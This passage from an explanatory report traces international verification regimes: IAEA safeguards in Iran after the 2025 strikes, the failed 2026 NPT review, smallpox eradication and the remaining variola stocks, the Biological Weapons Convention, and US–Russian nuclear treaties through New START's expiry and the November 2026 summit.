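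Iran had cut back inspectors' access in 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal. From then on, the Agency could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. On 12 June 2025, a day before the first strikes, its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The war interrupted a system that was already working badly, though inspectors were still measuring most of the declared uranium.

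According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Agency can no longer account for 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%, though inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it before the attacks. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) cites an earlier warning from the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. By December 2026, nobody outside Iran had verified the stock for almost eighteen months.

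The strikes also prevented the inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had just declared. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Commercial satellite images have filled a little of the gap. They showed damage at several sites and regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium, but they cannot show how much uranium is inside.

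Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible under attack. In November 2026 it told the Agency that talks could not go ahead while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also worried about leaks because the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme. Murphy reports that the United States and three European governments, citing Grossi, replied that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning.

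Inspectors left Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026 because of the danger, but danger is a weaker explanation for their limited access in the months between. In November 2025, IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many undamaged facilities, while Iran was still withholding access to the bombed ones and the report it owed on their contents. Iran was evidently choosing which sites to open. The threat of further strikes may well have influenced that choice, because telling inspectors where the uranium is could also reveal its location to an attacker.

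The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, so it may have delayed an Iranian weapon more than inspections could have. It also left the most dangerous material unaccounted for. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, remains legally binding, and the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend it, but the agreement is no longer being carried out at any declared site except Bushehr.

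The great powers also no longer agree on what to do about Iran. Russia and China voted to put pressure on it in 2010. But on the day that Western governments pressed Iran at the board, Sputnik's *Russia, China, Iran Call Dialogue Only Way to Resolve Situation* (2026) reported that the two countries had taken a joint position with Iran in favor of dialogue.

### The 2026 review of the treaty

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided after four weeks not to submit his last draft to the conference.

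The immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball, citing unnamed diplomats, write that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving future reviews as a separate decision. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

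The war in Ukraine also affected the draft. The negotiators in New York removed a reference to the IAEA's safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently because Russia objected, even though Russia was accepting IAEA staff at the plant. In 2022 Russia had blocked the whole final document over its occupation of the plant.

Conflict between great powers does not explain every failed review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Earlier reviews failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty outlasted them. The 2026 meeting broke down over Iran, but Chatham House suspects that it might otherwise have broken down over something else. Members also disagreed about disarmament, after the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals had expired.

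These failures have had limited practical effect. The treaty still has 191 parties, its obligations remain in force, and the safeguards agreements do not depend on a review document. The greater danger is that the failures could gradually weaken support for the treaty among states without nuclear weapons. Those states accepted inspections partly in return for a promise of disarmament, and the review is where they can hold the nuclear powers to it. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judges that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but do little to act on it. No member has left since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The next review conference is due in 2031.

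## Smallpox eradication and the ban on biological weapons during and after the Cold War

Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium and compare the total with what a country has declared. Inspectors can't check stocks of microbes this way, because microbes multiply. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union still worked with dozens of other countries to eradicate smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated. In the 1970s, both also signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale.

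### The Soviet proposal of 1958

Smallpox, caused by the variola virus, killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form. By the 1950s vaccination had largely ended the disease in Europe and North America, but it was still widespread in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had boycotted WHO for most of the previous decade.

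Zhdanov argued that a joint campaign would cost less than vaccinating every country's population indefinitely. The Soviet Union had eliminated its own smallpox by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year across the borders with Iran and Afghanistan. He offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

The historian Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox was partly a competitive move. The United States was WHO's largest donor and was paying for a campaign against malaria in which the Soviet Union had no part. Officials in Washington thought the Soviets could join that campaign if they wanted to cooperate. The World Health Assembly endorsed smallpox eradication in 1959 but gave it no special funds, and for several years the programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

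Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, argue that historians who rely on American accounts undervalue these years. India ran trial campaigns in one district of every state in 1960 and 1961 and began a national programme in 1962. Peru and Venezuela, which had already eliminated the disease, stamped out outbreaks imported from Brazil. Bhattacharya and Campani also report that in 1963 the American delegation proposed giving the programme $10 million from WHO's regular budget, but lost the vote. If so, the delay owed more to reluctance to pay, and less to rivalry, than Manela's account suggests.

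In 1965 President Johnson publicly committed the United States to helping end smallpox by 1975. The malaria campaign was failing by then, and the Vietnam War was damaging the country's reputation in poorer states. Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that the United States cooperated with others. In 1966 the World Health Assembly still argued for three days over funding a ten-year plan, which would cost WHO $2.4 million a year. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60 (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*).

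### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

The intensified campaign began in January 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. Until then most countries had relied on mass vaccination, and health workers tended to vaccinate whoever was easiest to reach. In India, some schoolchildren were vaccinated several times so that officials could fill their quotas, while children outside school received no vaccine, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. Henderson's team also arranged independent tests of the vaccines intended for the programme in 1967, and perhaps 80% or more were seriously substandard.

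The new plan added surveillance and containment, often called ring vaccination. Every clinic and hospital reported its number of smallpox cases each week, even if it was zero. A small team then went to each outbreak, isolated the patients, vaccinated the people around them and searched for further cases. Smallpox suited this method unusually well because the virus had no animal host and passed directly between people. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, and people without symptoms did not spread it. A ring of immune people around each patient therefore stopped the virus from spreading further.

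In India the weekly reports arrived late or not at all, so the programme sent 130,000 health workers to search villages, and eventually every house, in sweeps lasting ten days. The first sweeps found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case just over 18 months later. In Indonesia a worker could survey a wide area by visiting schools with a picture of a child with smallpox, because children between 8 and 12 knew which houses had cases.

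Henderson gave ring vaccination some of the credit, but he thought a reliable vaccine that survived tropical heat and a new forked needle that needed only a quarter of the usual dose mattered even more. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had any containment teams.

The number of countries where smallpox was endemic fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973. Wars caused some of the worst setbacks. Refugees returning to Bangladesh after its war of independence brought smallpox back to the country, which had eliminated it, and refugees from the fighting in Ethiopia took it into Somalia. Manela describes eradication teams in South Asia that vaccinated people by force, in extreme cases during military-style raids.

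The last natural case of smallpox was in Merka, Somalia, in October 1977. An international commission confirmed its eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

### Why rivalry did not stop the campaign

Between 1967 and 1979, international donors spent $98 million on smallpox eradication, and the countries that had the disease spent about $200 million. In 1968 alone, the United States spent $92.8 million vaccinating its own people against smallpox, which it no longer had. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that the United States now saves the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days. Returns this large gave both superpowers enough reason to take part, even without goodwill between them.

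The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine. The United States paid $25 million directly into the programme and was the largest donor to the international bodies that supplied about a third of the $98 million.

Manela adds that the leaders of both countries lost interest once they had approved the campaign, which left the work to officials such as Henderson and his Soviet counterpart, Dmitry Venediktov. The Soviets had wanted a Russian in charge, but Venediktov told Henderson that they had "checked you out" and would support him. When some Soviet vaccine proved poor, Henderson had the problem fixed quietly. More political attention, which long-term governance usually needs, might have done harm here, because a public quarrel over bad vaccine would have been hard to contain. WHO also helped by taking the credit, which neither superpower would have given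 to the other. Manela warns that Henderson's recollections make the relationship sound smoother than it appears in the archives.

Both governments also funded the campaign partly because they were competing for influence in the countries that had smallpox. One American official defended spending on foreign health programmes by arguing that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty".

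### The last two virus stocks

Laboratories still held the virus after it had disappeared from nature. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in a building that housed one of these laboratories, and died. Other institutes destroyed their samples or handed them over. *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017) reports that by 1984 only two official stocks remained, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its stock to Vector, a research centre at Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk.

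A WHO committee decided in 1986 that both countries should destroy their stocks once scientists had recorded the virus's genetic sequence. The World Health Assembly later set a date of June 1999 and then postponed it. Its *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised a "further, temporary" retention that has now lasted 24 years. The United States and Russia have resisted destruction, arguing that research on drugs and vaccines needs the live virus. Critics reply that keeping it risks another escape. The Assembly endorsed retention again in 2024 and plans its next review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

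WHO still inspects both sites, even though the United States has left the organization. A 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect each site every two years, and WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight visits to Atlanta and seven to Koltsovo since 2009. The latest visits were to Koltsovo in November 2025 and to Atlanta in late April 2026, three months after the United States completed its withdrawal. WHO (2026) reports that the Atlanta visit found nothing that needed immediate correction.

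Some visits have been late. Koltsovo had none between February 2019 and October 2023, and Atlanta had none between May 2019 and May 2022. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains most of the delay at both sites. The invasion of Ukraine may have lengthened the gap at Koltsovo, but inspectors have been there twice since the invasion began.

These inspections check only whether the virus is stored safely and the research is safe, so they cannot show that no other stock exists. Not Even Past, a public history site, notes that live virus has turned up unexpectedly in unauthorised laboratories. It also recounts that a former senior official of the Soviet weapons programme said in 1992 that the Soviet Union had weaponised smallpox and secretly stored a large amount. Vector was part of that programme until the early 1990s. In May 1991 a WHO commission inspected one of Vector's laboratories and approved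 a project there to sequence the virus, but it had been asked only to assess the research proposal and not to look for weapons.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and could give smaller states a cheap substitute for one. Britain had already proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons. The Soviet Union first insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time, then dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

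Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons for delivering them. They also may not help anyone else obtain such weapons. They had nine months to destroy what they held or convert it to peaceful use. The convention protects their right to exchange biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. An older treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, explicitly bans the use of biological weapons in war.

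Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends largely on its owner's intentions, since vaccine and weapons research can use the same microbes and equipment. American planners in 1946 had seen a similar problem with nationally owned nuclear plants and concluded that inspectors could not handle it. The 1972 treaty does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which kept the treaty's official texts, each had a veto there.

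### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk release

The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to hide part of the work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, more than any other biological weapons programme in history. Soviet officials seem to have doubted that the United States had ended its own programme, and the convention gave them no way to check. Zhdanov, who had proposed eradicating smallpox, reportedly chaired a council that supervised the Soviet programme's science in the 1970s.

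In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and repeated this when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980. The United States never took the case to the Security Council. As late as 1988, Soviet doctors toured the United States with evidence for the meat theory and convinced some American scientists.

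Proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind from the facility, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. It had taken thirteen years to establish the cause of dozens of deaths in a large city, and a secret laboratory that had no accident would have been much harder to detect.

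### The trilateral visits and the rejected protocol

Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let each other's experts visit suspect sites. Experts visited civilian sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994, but the governments could not agree on terms for visiting military ones, and the process gradually ended. Russia has never admitted foreign inspectors to its main military biological laboratories. The US State Department has said for several years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

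Members of the convention meanwhile negotiated a protocol on verification. It would have required members to declare certain laboratories and allow visits to them, and created an organisation to investigate suspected violations. In July 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected the draft. Its delegation said the measures would not catch a determined cheat and could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets.

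Supporters conceded that no inspector could prove a country innocent, but thought visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. The evidence is mixed. The trilateral visits never reached the places that mattered most. UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers, which the Security Council had imposed after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1995 they worked out, partly from import records, that Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme. The protocol would have given its inspectors weaker powers than those used in Iraq.

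Members held no serious negotiations on verification for the next 21 years. They met yearly to discuss subjects such as disease surveillance and national laws, and kept a system of annual reports on their laboratories, though many members never submit one. In 2006 they created a support unit of three people, which now has four. The IAEA, by comparison, has hundreds of inspectors. The convention's annual budget was about $1.4 million in the late 2010s and has remained in the low millions.

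### Meetings since the invasion of Ukraine

During the war in Ukraine, Russia used the convention's complaint procedures against the United States and Ukraine. Soon after the invasion it claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons, which both countries denied. At Russia's request, members held a formal consultation in Geneva in September 2022, only the second in the convention's history, but they reached no agreement. Russia then became the first member to complain to the Security Council. On 2 November the Council voted on Russia's proposal for an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

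A few weeks later the convention's five-yearly review conference could not agree on an assessment of how the treaty was working, but it added the fourth staff member and set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on the agenda again. The conference's president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, later called this an achievement "against all odds". The war had taken up much of the members' time, but they still restarted work that the United States had ended in 2001.

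By August 2026 the working group had agreed, or nearly agreed, 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would create two permanent mechanisms, one to review developments in science and the other to organise international cooperation and aid. Members had settled the section on annual reports and almost all of the section on compliance. They still disagreed on parts of the text about trade restrictions and sanctions, and CBW Events reports no specific progress on a trust fund for cooperation on the session's final day.

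Even if the group agreed on everything, the deal would not create inspectors, because the compliance section deals with what future talks on verification should cover. But Bencini warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", and individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, thinks the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice. The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the session that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and warned that artificial intelligence was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain.

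### What separates the two cases

Relations between the superpowers do not predict these outcomes well. The smallpox campaign expanded during the Vietnam War. The Soviet weapons programme grew in the early 1970s, when relations between the two governments were unusually good. The protocol collapsed in 2001, and Russia was not the main obstacle.

Smallpox workers could track their progress because each case had a rash, and outsiders could check whether they had reached their target of zero cases. Counting cases took effort, because health services in the early 1960s were reporting perhaps one in a hundred. Nobody can count the biological weapons that a ban has prevented, so in years without an incident its supporters have little evidence of success to show a finance ministry.

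Some governments hid smallpox cases. Henderson and Klepac note that officials in Somalia refused to report cases until they had become epidemics. But a hidden outbreak soon becomes visible as it spreads, and the country that hid it suffers first. A weapons laboratory is easier to keep secret, and the government that runs it expects to gain from doing so.

The convention also required both superpowers to give up a weapon, which the eradication campaign did not. This difference is important but does not fully explain why the Soviet Union cheated. Both countries had large nuclear arsenals, yet American leaders concluded that they could do without biological weapons, while Soviet leaders decided to build more. The lack of verification may have influenced the Soviet decision, because the Soviet Union could expect to avoid detection and could not confirm that the United States had stopped.

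Two cases that differ in all these ways cannot show which difference was decisive. The virus stocks are a useful third case because they are of obvious military interest, but inspections of them have continued through the war in Ukraine. Both governments want to keep the virus, and inspectors check only that it is kept safely. Rivals can evidently sustain an inspection system for a long time if it requires little of them, but such a system would not have exposed the Soviet programme.

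The two efforts also had to last for very different lengths of time. The smallpox campaign needed the superpowers to cooperate only until the last case, since no later quarrel could bring the disease back by itself, while the ban on biological weapons has to survive every quarrel. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 2% chance each year of abandoning its commitment. The chance that it keeps it for the 13 years from 1967 to 1980 is 0.98¹³, or about 77%. Over 50 years the chance falls to 36%, and over a century to 13%.

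Eradication made the ban on biological weapons more important. Countries stopped vaccinating after 1980, so most people alive today have no immunity to smallpox, and a smallpox weapon would be more dangerous now than when Zhdanov proposed eradication. The campaign has ended, but it left the permanent task of guarding the two stocks and making sure that nobody has a third.

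## US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms agreements, 1963 to 2026

The smallpox inspections have lasted partly because they require little of either government. For half a century the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also had treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. From 1988 they let each other's inspectors visit missile sites to check compliance. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, when neither side had inspected the other for almost six years.

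### The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, while his military advisers pressed for air strikes. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to do so. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

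Slow communications made the Cuban missile crisis harder to control. One of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded, and before Kennedy had answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals, which opened that August. The "hotline" used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. The two leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the United States explained its fleet's movements.

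The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a complete ban had begun in 1958 and stalled over inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake from a distance, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty avoided this dispute by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside the testing country, with aircraft, satellites and instruments that picked up radioactive debris.

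This is the strongest case of danger leading to governance, because two leaders who had been deadlocked for years reached both agreements within ten months of nearly going to war. The hotline directly addressed a fault the crisis had exposed. The crisis only partly explains the test ban. Radioactive fallout had already alarmed people in many countries, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with the West. The crisis probably affected the treaty's timing more than its contents.

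The crisis also made the arms race worse. Soviet leaders resolved never again to be so badly outnumbered, and over the next decade they expanded their arsenal from a few dozen intercontinental missiles to more than 1,500. Testing moved underground, and each superpower carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, an organisation in Vienna runs about 300 stations that monitor the world for nuclear explosions, though this has not settled every dispute. In February 2026, a senior American official said that China had carried out nuclear explosions and tried to hide them (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). China denied it.

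### Limits and inspections from 1972 to 2009

The later agreements limited the weapons themselves. As the limits became more detailed, each side needed more access to the other's territory to check compliance.

| Agreement | In force | Main limits | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, at about 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet | Satellites |
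| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then satellites |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, data exchanges and 28 short-notice inspections a year |
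| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers each | Satellites, data exchanges and 18 inspections a year |

The 1972 accords limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide launchers from them. But satellite images do not show how many warheads a missile carries. The interim agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries put several on each missile, so their arsenals grew while they kept to the limits. The ABM Treaty restricted defences because each side would have responded to a better defence by building more missiles.

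The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, many of them carried on trucks that were easy to hide. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. Each also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. One of New START's American negotiators wrote in the Arms Control Association's *New START* that these inspections were a major breakthrough and that each treaty built on what officials had learned from carrying out the one before. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of developing a banned cruise missile.

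START I covered long-range weapons. The parties counted warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile and multiplying it by the number of missiles of that type, regardless of how many warheads each missile carried. START I expired on 5 December 2009 and New START took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). There were no inspections during the fourteen months in between. A 2002 agreement still capped deployed warheads at 2,200, but it had no inspections of its own.

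### How New START worked

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out its three limits for each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use, so that neither side could keep many spare launchers ready for a rapid build-up

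These limits left out many warheads. The treaty counted a heavy bomber as one warhead even if it could carry 16 or more, and it did not count warheads in storage. Each country therefore still has more than 5,000 warheads in total.

Under New START, each side gave the other a database twice a year listing its missiles, launchers and bombers by number, type and location. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Between exchanges, the two sides notified each other of changes. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reports that the United States told Russia whenever one of its heavy bombers left the country for more than 24 hours. The two countries exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year and more than 25,000 by February 2023.

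Inspectors then checked the database. Each country could make 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the host opened its front end. The host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, but the inspectors had to be able to count them and compare the number with the database. START I had allowed 28 inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each New START inspection covered more and that Russia had fewer sites left to visit.

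Inspectors saw only a few missiles a year, so the system relied on the fear of being caught. If, for example, a country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, an inspector choosing at random would have had a 10% chance of picking an overloaded one. With ten inspections a year, the chance of finding at least one would have been 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in the first year and 88% over two years. A real cheat might have lowered the chance of detection by hiding the extra warheads at a few bases, but could not have known which bases the inspectors would pick.

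### Verification stopped before the limits did

The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, two days before it would have expired. They had still not resumed inspections when the commission that handled treaty disputes last met in October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

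In August 2022 Russia formally stopped cooperating on inspections to protest American support for Ukraine, according to Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Russia also complained that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reports that the American government denied that sanctions had this effect. In November Russia called off a meeting of the commission in Egypt.

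President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. He said Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms talks (Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*). He promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but a week later Russia stopped sending notifications. The United States responded by barring Russian inspectors and withholding most of its own notifications. Neither move affected older agreements. The State Department (2023) said that the United States would keep giving notice of missile launches and major exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989.

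New START was in force for fifteen years, but inspectors worked for only the first nine. Each side missed more than 100 inspections that the treaty allowed in the almost six years after they stopped. The two sides also stopped regularly exchanging data about three years before the treaty's limits ended.

### Lost knowledge and practice

In March 2022 Russia had 1,474 deployed warheads on 526 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. By January 2025 the US government could no longer give such totals. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) also states that, without notifications from Russia, the United States had lost one of its main ways of learning which weapons Russia was scrapping or converting, and could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty.

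Satellites still show silos, submarines and bombers, so neither country could secretly build hundreds of new launchers. But many missiles have room for more warheads than they carry, and satellites cannot see whether any have been added. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) note that American submarines carried missiles in 24 tubes until New START reduced the number to 20. They think the navy could reverse the change fairly easily, and expect that submarines may leave port with more warheads without Russia knowing. This uncertainty could lead each side to plan for the worst case and build more weapons than it otherwise would.

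The loss of experienced people is harder to measure. Inspectors learn by working on the other country's bases with its officers, and by February 2026 nobody had done so for six years, long enough for many officers to change posts twice. A short break seems to do much less harm. After the gap between START I and New START, both countries carried out all 18 inspections in the new treaty's first year, when they could still call on people who had worked under START I.

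A future treaty would also need a new database, because returning inspectors would have no record of what had moved in the meantime. Inspectors returning to Iran's bombed sites would have the same problem.

### After 5 February 2026

Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's central limits for one more year. The United States never formally replied. In the treaty's final days, President Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, discussed the limits with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi during talks about Ukraine. According to Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026), the two sides reached an understanding that both countries would keep to the limits for at least six months while they negotiated a new treaty. One American official called it a "handshake" deal. The State Department's arms control officials took no active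 part in the talks.

It is unclear whether the two presidents ever approved the deal. Trump's press secretary did not know of any deal, and Trump wrote that experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that both sides would act responsibly and wanted talks soon, but found it "hard to imagine any informal extension". A few days later, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said he had reason to believe that the United States would observe the limits for the foreseeable future (San Mateo Daily Journal).

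The SALT II treaty of 1979 is a precedent for keeping to arms limits without a treaty in force. It never took effect, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances in the US Senate, but both countries largely kept to it until 1986. SALT II mostly limited launchers, which satellites could count. By contrast, Lewis and Stein point out that the 2026 understanding had no agreed definitions and no verification, so each side could decide what to count.

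The promised negotiations did not happen. On 5 August, when the reported six months ran out, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. The United States still wanted a better agreement that included China.

China has roughly 620 warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The Chinese government argues that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, should make deep cuts first. China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

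On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for the first summit of its kind. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that in a joint statement they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The leaders also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The White House also issued the text, as Ulebor (2026) notes in *Trump, Putin, Xi agree to nuclear risk talks*.

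The statement contained no limits and no timetable. Putin told reporters nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The day after the summit, his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the statement might become a starting point but there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026)).

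There were some small signs of movement. In his published remarks, Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. Trump said China had in effect asked him to give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do for me", although he thought a country needs only about ten. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had suggested that a commitment to dialogue, with clear orders to officials to begin, would be a significant result. The leaders made the commitment. China's foreign minister said working-level coordination would follow, but none of the three governments announced a date or named a negotiator.

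The joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" is a poor predictor of later cooperation. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

### Why the agreements collapsed

The war in Ukraine is the most obvious explanation for Russia's suspension of New START, and the one Putin gave. He said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear bases while the United States and its allies wanted to see it defeated. Ukrainian drones had also hit a base for Russia's long-range bombers in December 2022, and Putin claimed that Western specialists had helped. Inspections are hard to defend at home if people believe they could guide an attack, whether or not they would. Iran has similar worries about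 inspections of its bombed sites.

But inspections had stopped two years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and a war against the other side's partner has not always prevented agreement. In May 1972 President Nixon went to Moscow to sign the first accords within three weeks of ordering mines laid in North Vietnam's ports, which Soviet ships were using. The war in Ukraine then kept inspections from restarting. The United States and Russia had held three rounds of talks on nuclear stability under President Biden, but the United States broke them off after the invasion. Without the war, inspectors would quite likely have returned once the pandemic eased.

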